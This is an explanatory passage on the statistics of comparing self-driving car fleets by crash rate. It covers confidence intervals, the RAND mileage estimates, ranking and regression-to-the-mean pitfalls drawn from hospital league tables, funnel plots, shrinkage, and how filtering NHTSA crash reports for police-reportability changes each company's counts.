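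Suppose instead that Fleet A stays at 10 crashes in 5 million miles, and Fleet B drives 4 million more miles at its measured crash rate, bringing it to 20 crashes in 5 million miles. The interval narrows to 0.89–4.8. Adding 4 million miles to the small fleet narrows the interval more than adding 495 million miles to the large one.

Even a very long record for one company's fleet therefore can't make up for a rival's short one. With more data on the larger fleet, we could estimate its safety more precisely, but we would be barely closer to knowing which fleet is safer.

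### Large differences can show in a few crashes

Even a small number of crashes can be enough to tell two fleets apart. If two fleets drive equal distances and one has no crashes while the other has six, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^6, or 0.03, which is significant at the 0.05 level. If one fleet has one crash, the other needs at least eight for the difference to be significant.

The last two rows of the table also show that a fivefold difference in police-reportable crashes has an 80% chance of showing up after 2.4 million miles per fleet, and a tenfold difference after less than a million. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson similarly found that, for a sevenfold difference, the standard test reaches 80% power with expected counts of about 2 and 14.

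A very large fleet can also serve as a well-measured benchmark for a small one. If a large fleet has 200 crashes in 400 million miles, a small fleet with the same true rate would average half a crash per million miles. If the small fleet has five crashes in its first million miles, the chance of seeing five or more with equal rates is about 1 in 5,000. Waiting for 25 or 50 crashes before issuing a warning would put people at risk for no good statistical reason.

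Those five crashes are too few to show precisely how much worse the small fleet is. The measured ratio is 10, but the exact interval runs from 3.2 to 24. It would be fair to say that the small fleet has "several times as many crashes per mile", since the evidence is not precise enough to support "ten times as many".

Even a large measured difference may not be statistically significant if the counts are small. Fay gives an example with 2 events in one group and 9 in another with slightly less exposure, a nearly fivefold difference in rates. The two-sided p-value was 0.0501 and the interval for the ratio ended at 1.0005, so the result just missed significance. Another accepted definition of the two-sided p-value gave 0.033 for almost identical data. When significance depends on which definition is used, the interval is more informative than the word "significant". Here it puts the first group's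 rate between about 2% and 100% of the second group's.

### What "no significant difference" means

A nonsignificant result means that the data are compatible with equal rates, but they may be just as compatible with a large difference. For Fleets A and B, the difference was not significant, but the interval included ratios from 0.46 to 6.9. A headline calling the two fleets "equally safe" would be as unjustified as one calling Fleet B twice as dangerous.

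If Fleet B's true crash rate were exactly twice Fleet A's, and the fleets drove 1 million and 5 million miles, the two-sided test would have a power of only about 15%, meaning it would find a significant difference about 15% of the time.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. If Fleet A has 10 crashes in 5 million miles, Fleet B needs at least 7 in 1 million before the difference is significant, which is 3.5 times Fleet A's measured rate. If Fleet B's true rate is only twice Fleet A's, the difference can reach significance here only when the measured gap is much larger than the true one. If people publicize only the significant comparisons, the published differences between small fleets will tend to be exaggerated.

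Showing that two fleets are about equally safe requires a different test. The analyst first decides how large a difference in crash rates would matter, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates lies within that margin. Suppose a difference of up to 20% is acceptable, and two fleets have driven the same number of miles and had the same number of crashes. Each fleet would need about 230 crashes for the 95% interval to stay between 0.83 and 1.2. At 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, that is about 180 million miles per fleet. Two fleets with three crashes each would also have a ratio of 1, but the interval would be far too wide to show that they are about equally safe.

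### The RAND calculation of 2016

The first well-known statement of the problem was *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show how safe they are compared with human drivers. They used the 2013 rates for human drivers in the US, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

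| What the driving must demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

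The 275 million miles in the first row again comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The second row corresponds to 96 events of any type, because a count of 96 has a relative error of 1.96/√96, or 20%, at the 95% level. The third row corresponds to about 99 events.

Kalra and Paddock converted miles into years by imagining 100 cars driving around the clock, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. This fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, showing this from death counts would take 215 billion miles and almost 10,000 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving alone before putting them on sale.

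They also showed that the required mileage depends on statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. If the measured death rate matched the true one, a 20% reduction would reach significance after about 5 billion miles. But the measured rate is about equally likely to fall above or below the true one by chance, so the power would be only 50%. Raising it to 80% takes 11 billion miles.

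These figures understate the miles needed to compare two companies, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, though they acknowledged that it isn't. One year's deaths give only an estimate, many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the rate changes over time (in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles). They noted that accounting for this uncertainty would require a two-sample test and more miles, but didn't say how many. For two equally large fleets whose death rates differ by 20%, the log-ratio formula, with the same one-sided test and 80% power, gives about 26 billion miles per fleet, more than twice the RAND figure for one fleet.

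One objection to the calculation is that it uses only miles and crashes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher argues that nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that give some confidence in its safety before it drives. The researcher thinks it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. Including this prior confidence can reduce the mileage needed, but the conclusion then depends heavily on the starting assumptions, and the researcher still considers strong safety claims hard to prove. Comparing two rival companies also requires deciding how much prior confidence to give each.

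When the RAND report appeared, Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and been in 11 crashes. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as warning that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. That was right for deaths and for modest differences in injuries, but not for large differences in crash rates, which can be detected within a few million miles according to RAND's own formulas.

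Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that the obstacle would shrink as fleets grew, since 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. Waymo's growth has confirmed this. The company had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024 and added more than 220 million in the next 18 months. It now drives about nine times as many miles a year as RAND's imaginary 100-car fleet.

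Waymo has driven more miles than any figure in the RAND table for injuries or crashes. It estimates that through June 2026 it had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That 82% reduction is far too large to be luck. For deaths, its 271.3 million miles were just short of the 275 million in the table's first row. That threshold applies only to a record with no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. At its recent pace, Waymo would take more than 50 years to drive the 11 billion miles needed to confirm a 20% reduction in deaths.

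## What goes wrong when several companies are ranked?

A ranking of companies by crash rate tends to have the smallest fleets at the top and the bottom, even when every company's cars are equally safe. Ranking also involves many comparisons at once, so luck alone will often make at least one gap look significant. Most of the statistical work on these problems concerns hospitals, surgeons and schools, which British and American authorities were publicly ranking in the 1990s.

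### Small fleets at both ends of the table

Suppose a fleet with a true rate of 2 crashes per million miles drives 0.5 million miles, so it would have one crash on average. It has a 37% chance of no crashes, which would give it a measured rate of zero that no other fleet could beat. It also has a 26% chance of two or more crashes, which would make its measured rate at least double the true rate. A fleet with the same true rate that drives 250 million miles would average 500 crashes, and its measured rate would almost always be between 1.8 and 2.2 crashes per million miles.

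The table extends this to five fleets, all with a true rate of 2 per million. The chances come from the Poisson model, with ties shared equally.

| Miles driven | Expected crashes | Chance of having the lowest rate | Chance of having the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 1 | 39% | 28% |
| 2 million | 4 | 27% | 28% |
| 10 million | 20 | 17% | 20% |
| 50 million | 100 | 10% | 14% |
| 250 million | 500 | 7% | 10% |

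If mileage made no difference, every chance would be 20%. Instead, the smallest fleet ranks first or last 67% of the time, and the largest only 17% of the time. Real fleets' mileages vary about as widely as those in this example.

The same pattern appears in many real rankings. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) gives the example of kidney cancer rates in US counties. The counties with the lowest rates tend to be rural and in the Midwest, South and West. The counties with the highest rates are also mostly rural, in the same regions, and often next door. In a county of 100 people, one death is enough to move the county from the lowest rates to the highest. Someone who saw only the low-rate counties might wrongly credit clean air and fresh food.

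Schools are another example. In the late 1990s, the Gates Foundation began paying to break up large American schools, partly because small schools were unusually common among the best performers. Wainer and a colleague checked 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. The smallest 3% of schools made up 12% of the 50 with the highest fifth-grade scores, but also 18% of the 50 with the lowest. Average fifth-grade scores had no apparent relation to school size.

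Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, found this pattern in a league table of 152 English hospital trusts (organizations that run one or more hospitals). Of the 20 trusts named as best or worst for mortality, 13 had fewer than 65,000 admissions a year. None of the 27 largest trusts was among the 20.

### Ten pairs among five companies

Five companies form ten pairs. If all five fleets are equally safe and an analyst tests each pair at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 29% when the fleets' expected crash counts are large and equal. It would be 40% (1 − 0.95^10) if the ten tests were independent, but they overlap because each fleet is in four pairs. A headline comparing the best company with the worst has the same problem, because its writer picked the largest of ten gaps after seeing the data.

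The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of pairs. With 10 pairs, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. To detect a twofold difference in crash rates with 80% power, two equally large fleets would then need about 125 crashes between them instead of about 75.

With hundreds of units, such a strict threshold would miss too many real problems. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, recommend instead controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the units flagged. They roughly estimate this rate for HealthGrades, an American company that rates hospitals. By luck alone, its method would give about 5% of hospitals the lowest rating and another 5% the highest. It actually gave each of these ratings to 10 to 15% of hospitals, so between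 a third and a half of the hospitals with either rating probably got it by luck.

### Regression to the mean

A company that ranks last in one year will probably look better in the next, even if nothing about its cars has changed. Its position was partly due to bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose five equally safe fleets each average four crashes a year. In a given year, the fleet with the most crashes will have 6.4 on average. Its expected count for the next year is still four, a drop of more than a third. Any software update or regulatory order in between will therefore seem to have worked, while the fleet with the fewest crashes will seem to have become less safe.

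Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a hospital trust that was penalized in this way. England based each trust's target for reducing infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, on a single year's count. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases in 2002–03 but only 23 the next year, which was its baseline. It then had 40, 41 and 38 cases and missed its target three years in a row. A baseline averaged over several years would have been fairer.

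New York State published death rates for named heart surgeons. In one year, 46% of the surgeons moved from one half of the ranking to the other. About 50% would have moved if the order were random. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, thought this movement was inevitable when ranking people whose performance is broadly similar, though critics had taken it as evidence that the state had adjusted badly for how ill the patients were.

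### Rechecking after every data release

NHTSA updates its crash files every month, so anyone can rerun a comparison 12 times a year. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test. For two equally safe fleets with large, steadily growing crash counts, it is about one in five after 12 tests and one in four after 20. An analyst who publishes as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05 therefore has a much higher than 5% chance of reporting a false alarm. Following ten pairs of fleets raises the chance further.

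Hospital regulators use methods designed for repeated checking. One is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score for each hospital. In the version Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe, the score changes each period according to z, the number of standard deviations by which deaths exceed the expected number:

New score = old score + 2 × (z − 1), or zero if that is negative

The default thresholds are 3 for an alert and 5 for an alarm. Three successive periods with z = 2 raise the score from 0 to 2, 4 and then 6, which triggers the alert in the second period and the alarm in the third. The score can't fall below zero, so a long good record doesn't offset a recent decline. That would be useful for fleets whose software changes often, but with only a few crashes per period, the score would have to use Poisson probabilities instead of z.

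An alert is only a reason to investigate. England's system for monitoring hospital deaths could track around 200,000 data series and produced about 30 alerts a quarter. The regulator first checked whether recording practices or an unusual mix of patients could explain the alerts. Of 85 alerts in the year to July 2008, including some from another monitoring group, it pursued 42 with the hospital concerned.

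### Slicing by city, year or software version

Dividing a large fleet's crashes by city or year leaves small counts, just as dividing them by crash type does. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues covered 64 police-reportable Waymo crashes in four cities over four years, an average of four crashes for each of the 16 combinations of city and year. If all 16 had the same expected count, the highest would have about eight crashes on average and the lowest about one. A table of the 16 rates would then show about an eightfold gap even though there was no real difference between them.

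News coverage often focuses on the outlier. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) did so again in its headline, with the two Austin crashes.

Dividing the data into smaller groups can also produce results that look too good. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over its 271.3 million miles, a 95% reduction. This implies that about three such crashes occurred. Waymo divides its mileage among five areas, so at least two of them had none, a 100% reduction. A Japanese edition of Waymo's safety page lists a 100% reduction for Los Angeles, but leaves the city out of its chart because Waymo had driven too few miles there for a significant result. Waymo (2025) made no comparison for Atlanta and Mountain View for the same reason.

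Waymo's expansion will create more small categories. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reports Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet size in 13 metropolitan areas, which range from over 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco to a few dozen in Denver. Waymo's recent mileage averages roughly 50,000 miles per vehicle per year, so 50 cars would drive about 2.5 million miles. At Waymo's overall rate of 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles, a fleet of that size would have a 48% chance of no airbag crash in a year. If it had one, its measured rate would be 0.4 per million miles, well above the company average.

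Comparing software versions is just as difficult. If Waymo released new software every month, each version would have about five airbag crashes. With the same release schedule and crash rate, a fleet that drives 1 million miles a quarter would average about one airbag crash every ten versions.

### Intervals for ranks

A rank can have a confidence interval, just as a rate can. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter calculated such intervals by simulation. A computer draws a plausible true rate for each institution from the range that institution's data allow, ranks the institutions by these rates, and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval for an institution's rank is the middle 95% of the ranks it receives.

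The intervals were very wide. When the two statisticians applied the method to 17 of New York's heart surgeons, they could confidently place only five in the upper or lower half. When they compared English schools and colleges by exam results, using a related method and adjusting for the students' earlier grades, about two-thirds of the possible pairs were too close to separate. They concluded that rankings can help identify extreme cases for further study but should not serve as "definitive judgments on individual institutions".

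A small fleet's crash rate can be so uncertain that the fleet could belong anywhere in the ranking. A fleet with no crashes in 0.5 million miles would top any ranking by observed crash rate, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0 to 7.4 crashes per million miles. If its competitors' true rates are all near 2, it could be the safest of them or the most dangerous.

### Funnel plots

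In *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance*, Spiegelhalter (2004) recommended replacing the ranked list with a chart. Each institution is a point, with its rate on the vertical axis and its size, or the number of events expected, on the horizontal axis. A horizontal line marks the average or a target. Two pairs of limits are drawn around that line, usually two and three standard deviations away. If all institutions had the same true rate, about 95% would fall within the inner pair and 99.8% within the outer pair. The limits are far apart for small institutions and close together for large ones, which gives the chart its funnel shape.

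With a shared rate of 2 crashes per million miles, a fleet with 0.5 million miles is above the 95% limit only if it has four or more crashes, a measured rate of at least 8 per million. A fleet with 250 million miles is above the limit at 2.18 per million. The chart doesn't rank the fleets, and a fleet with no crashes in 0.5 million miles is within the limits.

A small fleet can be unsafe and still fall inside the funnel. If its true crash rate were double the norm, it would have only a 14% chance of reaching four crashes in 0.5 million miles, and a 35% chance if its rate were triple. Even trivial differences can put very large institutions outside it. *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a summary of Spiegelhalter's research from REF, the British national assessment of university research, describes a version of the funnel that allows for differences the adjustments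 have missed. Its limits stop narrowing at high volumes and become nearly parallel.

A funnel plot compares each company with the average, so it doesn't test one company against another. In their 1996 paper, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter saw little justification for comparing schools with the average, because two schools can each be compatible with the average and still differ significantly from each other. A parent choosing between two schools needs a direct comparison, as does a passenger choosing between two robotaxis, but a regulator deciding which company to investigate can use the funnel plot.

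### Shrinkage, and what it can hide

Another approach is to adjust the rates before ranking them. If a small fleet has an extreme rate, luck is probably part of the reason, so the best estimate of its true rate is closer to the average for all fleets. Moving the rate toward that average is called shrinkage. Empirical Bayes methods use the fleets' data to estimate the average and how much true rates vary, and these estimates determine how far each rate moves.

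Suppose true rates vary around an average of 2 per million, with a standard deviation of 1. Under the usual model, which assumes the rates follow a gamma distribution, the calculation amounts to adding four crashes and 2 million miles to every fleet's record:

Shrunken rate = (4 + crashes) / (2 + million miles)

Adding four crashes and 2 million miles to each fleet's record gives a fleet with no crashes in 0.5 million miles a rate of 4/2.5, or 1.6 per million miles, instead of zero. With three crashes, it would get 2.8 instead of 6. A fleet with 400 crashes in 250 million miles stays at about 1.6, because the additions are small compared with its record. The two fleets therefore tie, which is reasonable given how little evidence the small fleet's record provides.

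The main objection to shrinkage is that it can hide a dangerous small fleet. Suppose a fleet's true rate is 10 crashes per million miles, five times the average, and it has five crashes in 0.5 million miles, the number expected at that rate. Its shrunken rate is 3.6, and the model's 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 6.3, which excludes the true rate. The model starts with a probability of only about 3 in a million that a fleet's true rate is above 10. But a fleet with an average true rate would have only a 0.4% chance of five or more crashes in that distance, so the five crashes should prompt an investigation.

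Shrinkage assumes that the institutions are broadly similar after suitable adjustments. That may be reasonable for heart surgeons in one state, but it's harder to defend for companies with different sensors, software and testing practices. Four or five companies are also too few to estimate how much true rates vary. An analyst could still use shrunken rates to predict future crashes, but should look for dangerous fleets in the unadjusted data.

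Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in England, shows the danger of dismissing a real warning. It was among the ten worst trusts in the league table that Tu and Gilthorpe studied, and like most of those ten it was small. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that two monitoring systems had been raising alerts about it since mid-2007, and that the trust repeatedly blamed the alerts on how it coded its records. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess mortality and serious organizational failures. Small size explains why so many small trusts are at the extremes, but it doesn't prove that any particular one is there by luck.

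### IIHS's death rates by car model

IIHS has published a ranking of car models by driver deaths about every three years since 1989. The latest, *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026), covers 2023 models and lists the 20 with the highest rates and the 20 with the lowest. The average was 37 driver deaths per million registered vehicle years (one vehicle registered for one year). The Kia Rio had the highest rate, 170, and six models had a rate of zero.

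IIHS takes several precautions against small counts. IIHS's *Driver death rates by make and model* includes a model only if it had at least 20 driver deaths or at least 100,000 registered vehicle years over the four years studied. The full table gives 95% confidence bounds for each rate. According to IIHS's *Procedure for calculating driver death rates by vehicle make and series* (2026), the analysts also combine up to four model years if the design didn't change significantly. They adjust the rates for drivers' age and sex, but not for how far or how fast people drive.

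At the minimum of 100,000 vehicle years, a model with the average death rate would average 3.7 deaths. This is about the least exposure at which zero deaths is significantly better than average, since the exact 95% upper limit for a count of zero is 3.69. But the models near the top of the list mostly belong to classes with low death rates. Midsize luxury SUVs average 17 deaths per million vehicle years, so a typical one would have an 18% chance of no deaths at the minimum exposure. So the order among the 20 safest models, whose rates run from 0 to 7 deaths per million vehicle years, means little.

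The top of the list also changes a great deal. Automotive Fleet listed 11 models with a rate of zero in the 2014 edition, and none of them was among the nine in the previous edition, which it covered in *Nine Vehicles Achieve 'Zero Fatality' Status* (2015). Some of that turnover comes from redesigns and new models. The bottom of the list is more consistent, with a Kia Rio ranked worst among both 2011 and 2023 models.

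The ranking is still informative because some differences between cars are very large. Minicars average 158 driver deaths per million vehicle years, compared with 7 for very large luxury cars. IIHS considers rates for whole classes more reliable than those for individual models.

No self-driving fleet would meet IIHS's minimum exposure of 100,000 vehicle years. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It would need 25 years to reach the minimum with 4,000 vehicles, or five years with 20,000. However, vehicle years understate robotaxis' exposure because they drive much more than private cars. If a private car covers about 11,000 miles a year, the minimum equals 1.1 billion miles, about four times Waymo's total so far.

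A driverless car also has no driver who could be killed, so a ranking of fleets would have to count something other than driver deaths. It could match the statistical strength of the IIHS minimum by requiring each fleet to drive enough miles for 3.7 expected events at the human rate. In the IIHS study of Waymo, the human rate for fatal crashes is 0.022 per million miles, so each fleet would need 168 million miles. Waymo has driven that far, but even Tesla's disputed total of 10 million miles is only 6% of the requirement.

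For police-reportable crashes, the same requirement would be only about 0.9 million miles. Tesla would just meet it with the 1 million unsupervised miles it announced in the summer of 2026, while Cruise and Zoox can't be assessed without comparable driverless mileage. The requirement is low for a ranking, because if a fleet just met it and had four crashes, its highest plausible crash rate would be nine times its lowest.

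## Are the companies' crash counts comparable?

The companies' crash counts in the federal files don't measure the same thing, though the intervals and tests in the previous sections assume they do. Most reports describe contacts too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police, and the share of such reports differs between companies. Removing them takes a lot of judgment and leaves much smaller counts. Teoh and colleagues removed such reports by hand for July 2021 to December 2024, and their results show how much the counts depend on an analyst's choices.

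### From 1,692 records to 159 crashes

The researchers began with 1,692 records, many of which described the same event. Cruise and its owner General Motors both had to report each Cruise crash. Waymo and Transdev, the contractor that handles its test drivers, both reported crashes of supervised Waymo cars. Companies also filed updates to earlier reports. The researchers merged the duplicates, which left 977 incidents.

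The researchers next removed incidents that weren't crashes of a self-driving car on a public road. In 88, the car was off public roads, such as in a parking garage or a hotel driveway. In 107, a person was driving. And 76 weren't really crashes, such as when a car ran over small debris or a parking gate's arm came down on it. Some incidents fell into more than one of these groups, so the total removed was 239. Two more had narratives too incomplete to judge, which left 736. If a safety monitor took over only to avoid an imminent crash, the researchers kept the incident and counted the automation as driving.

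Finally, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the car's costly sensors and company name. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79. To be cautious, they combined the two groups into 159 "possibly police-reportable" crashes, or 22% of the 736.

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* put the share of discarded crashes at roughly 25%, but that figure covers only the second step. Merging duplicates had already removed 42% of the records, and the judgment about the police later removed 78% of the remaining crashes.

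### How the researchers judged severity

The researchers asked what a reasonable person would do because many drivers don't report crashes even when the law requires it. More than half of US crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police, and neither were about a third of crashes with injuries. A robotaxi company under federal order reports far more of its crashes, so counting every crash that meets the legal threshold would make its cars look worse than human drivers.

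Counting only crashes above a set level of damage would also be unfair. Robotaxis carry expensive sensors in exposed places, where a very light impact can break them and leave the car unable to drive itself. The crash then looks serious because the repair is expensive and the car is towed. This can distort comparisons between companies too, since a fleet with more exposed sensors would have more costly crashes at the same impact speeds.

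Using reports through August 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 crashes in which tow trucks removed only the automated car, about five times as many as those in which they removed the other vehicle. Damage can't explain this, because the automated car is usually standing still when another vehicle hits it. Companies recover a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. If one company always sends a tow truck and another sends an employee to drive the car back, the first will have more "tow-away" crashes.

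To decide whether a crash was police-reportable, Teoh and colleagues considered the type of impact, the likely reason for any tow and the kind of injury. They counted every crash with an airbag deployment, but generally didn't count a crash just because someone complained of pain and then left the scene. A classification stood if two of the three authors agreed on it, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

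As a check on these labels, signs of police involvement were counted in the reports. They appeared in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. The order is reassuring, but the "no" group is so large that its 16% is about 92 crashes, compared with about 54 in the "yes" group. Police may have come to some of the minor crashes in the "no" group only because the car had no driver.

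Jang repeated the exercise with a language model and written criteria. On a sample matched to the IIHS study, the model classed 26.8% of crashes as possibly police-reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. Across all 736 crashes, those rates would give about 197 possibly reportable crashes instead of 159. Jang then edited 50 narratives to see what changed the model's classification. Adding a relevant fact, such as an injury or an airbag deployment, raised the classification at least 94% of the time. But edits that should not have mattered under the criteria also changed it in 18% of cases, and changing the operator's name did so in 14%. With such a method, the same crash could count against one company and not another. Human readers may be more consistent, but they work from the same vague narratives.

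How the "maybe" cases are counted can matter more than random error. Waymo's rate of 1.28 driverless crashes per million miles comes from 64 crashes, with an exact interval of 0.99 to 1.64. Counting only the 25 clear "yes" cases would give a rate of 0.50, far below the bottom of that interval.

### What filtering does to each company's count

The table shows how the 736 crashes and the 159 possibly police-reportable ones divide among the companies. The last two rows cover only driverless operation.

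| Company | All crashes | Possibly police-reportable | Share | Clear "yes" cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | 18% | 39 |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | 35% | 33 |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | 19% | 5 |
| Others | 54 | 10 | 19% | 3 |
| Waymo, driverless | 372 | 64 | 17% | 25 |
| Cruise, driverless | 112 | 41 | 37% | 27 |

In driverless operation, Waymo had more than three times as many crashes as Cruise before filtering. It had about one and a half times as many possibly police-reportable crashes, and slightly fewer clearly police-reportable ones. These comparisons don't show which fleet was safer, because they don't account for mileage. Even with perfect mileage figures, the ratio of the two companies' crash rates would change by a factor of 3.6 depending on which crash count the analyst used.

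Cruise's share of police-reportable crashes is about twice Waymo's, a gap too large to be due to chance. Part of the reason may be that T-bone collisions, in which the front of one vehicle hits the side of another, made up 29% of Cruise's police-reportable driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's. The researchers judged 72% of all T-bones to be police-reportable, compared with 20% of front-to-rear crashes. Road speed doesn't explain the gap, because 88% of those Cruise crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, where crashes are usually milder.

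A high share of police-reportable crashes among all reported crashes can also mean that a company records fewer trivial contacts. Suppose two fleets each have 20 police-reportable crashes over the same distance. If one company also reports 80 scrapes and the other reports 30, their shares are 20% and 40%, though their police-reportable crash rates are identical.

Zoox's observed share is almost the same as Waymo's, but it is based on 10 crashes out of 53, so the true share could plausibly be between 9% and 32%.

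Stricter filtering makes the crashes more alike but leaves fewer of them. The top of the exact interval for Zoox's expected count is 1.7 times the bottom with all 53 crashes, 3.8 times with the 10 that were possibly police-reportable, and 7.2 times with the five clear cases. An analyst who wants to avoid judgment altogether could count only crashes with serious injuries, which are harder to dispute, but only six of the 736 crashes qualify.

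Jang applied five definitions of a serious or police-reportable crash to 828 incidents from the same years, and the counts ranged from 103 to 295. The smallest count came from the definition that needs the least interpretation, which requires an airbag deployment or at least a minor visible injury. The largest came from counting crashes that the model classified as possibly police-reportable.

### Differences that remain after filtering

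Two police-reportable crashes can still come from very different kinds of driving. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data collected to monitor companies can validly be used to compare them only if exposure, driving conditions and the recording of events also match. The robotaxi files have several such mismatches, which don't all bias a comparison in the same direction.

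**Safety monitors** usually make a fleet look safer, because they prevent some crashes. Among the crashes that may have been police-reportable, 72% of Waymo's, 82% of Cruise's and none of Zoox's happened in driverless operation. Comparing Zoox's 10 crashes with Waymo's 64 driverless ones would therefore compare software backed by a human with software alone. The bias can reverse if a company uses monitors mainly for its least mature software or most difficult routes.

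Companies record **remote staff** differently in the federal files. A remote operator may drive the car from a distance, while a remote assistant only advises it, for example by confirming that it can go around a parked truck. The files use one code for both. Waymo uses remote assistance but enters "none" for the type of operator in its driverless cars, while Cruise entered "remote". Jang found that selecting only "none" for 2021 to 2024 yields 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, so an analyst who did this would wrongly conclude that Cruise had no driverless crashes. Including the "remote" code would add Cruise's crashes, but it could also add crashes that happened while a person was steering remotely.

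**Empty vehicles** make injury rates look lower. The car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable driverless crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that 81% of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone on board. In Jang's sample of 167 driverless crashes, 14% of those with an empty automated car caused an injury, compared with 44% of those with an occupied one. At these rates, if two fleets had the same number of crashes, a fleet whose cars were empty in a fifth of them would have 31% more injury crashes than one whose cars were empty in half. Jang warns that trips with and without passengers may also differ in route, time and speed. No company's mileage in the study was available separately for empty and occupied cars, so an analyst can't correct the rates.

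**The city** can bias a comparison either way. Human drivers had 4.63 police-reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.40 in San Francisco, but part of that gap may come from Arizona's lower reporting threshold, $300 of damage against California's $1,000. Waymo's rate was lower in Phoenix (1.10) than in San Francisco (1.56), though that difference could be due to chance. Adjusting robotaxi crash rates by the human ratio between the two cities could therefore make the comparison worse. This matters when comparing Cruise with Waymo, because 78% of Cruise's police-reportable driverless crashes were in San Francisco, compared with 39% of Waymo's.

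**Vague or redacted narratives** make a company look safer, because a reader who sees no evidence of a serious crash will usually classify it as minor. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the narratives, and some companies had withheld the whole text. In comments to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) complained that "minor damage" sometimes seemed to mean a scratched bumper and sometimes something like a broken rear windshield. Jang found 112 crashes where another field of the report recorded an airbag deployment. The model classed 20 of them as too minor for the police, each time because the narrative didn't mention the airbag. Companies also write the narratives themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion from only seven of the narratives.

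The reporting threshold introduced in June 2025 makes fleets that drove before it, such as Cruise's, look worse in unfiltered crash counts. Filtering should remove most of this difference, but IIHS is unsure whether reports under the new rules correspond to police-reported crashes.

In Jang's data, crashes appear to become milder, more serious or neither over the years, depending on how severity is defined. The share of crashes judged from their narratives to be possibly police-reportable fell from 36% in 2021–2024 to 20% in 2025–2026. The share involving an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow of either vehicle rose from 29% to 50%. The share involving an injury or an airbag deployment barely changed, from 12% to 13%.

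### Freeway driving and Tesla's Autopilot figures

Road type is another major difference, and it can affect crash rates. Tesla's customers used Autopilot, its Level 2 system, mostly on freeways, where crashes are less frequent. This favored Autopilot in the quarterly crash rates that Tesla published from 2018. Those rates implied that the cars crashed 43% less often per mile with Autopilot on than when drivers used only safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

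Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, adjusted for this. One study of drivers in their own cars put 93% of Autopilot miles on freeways, against 30% of miles without it. A larger study found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them, and 28% of its driving was on freeways. To convert a rate to that national mix, Goodall's method in effect multiplies it by the expected crash risk of the national mix and divides by that of the Autopilot mix:

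Adjustment for Autopilot = (0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) / (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) = 1.61

In the first quarter of 2021, this adjustment raised the Autopilot rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles. The rate without Autopilot rose only from 48.8 to 49.5, because that driving was already close to the national mix. Autopilot's apparent advantage therefore fell from 51% to 22%. Over all 11 quarters, the average advantage fell from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

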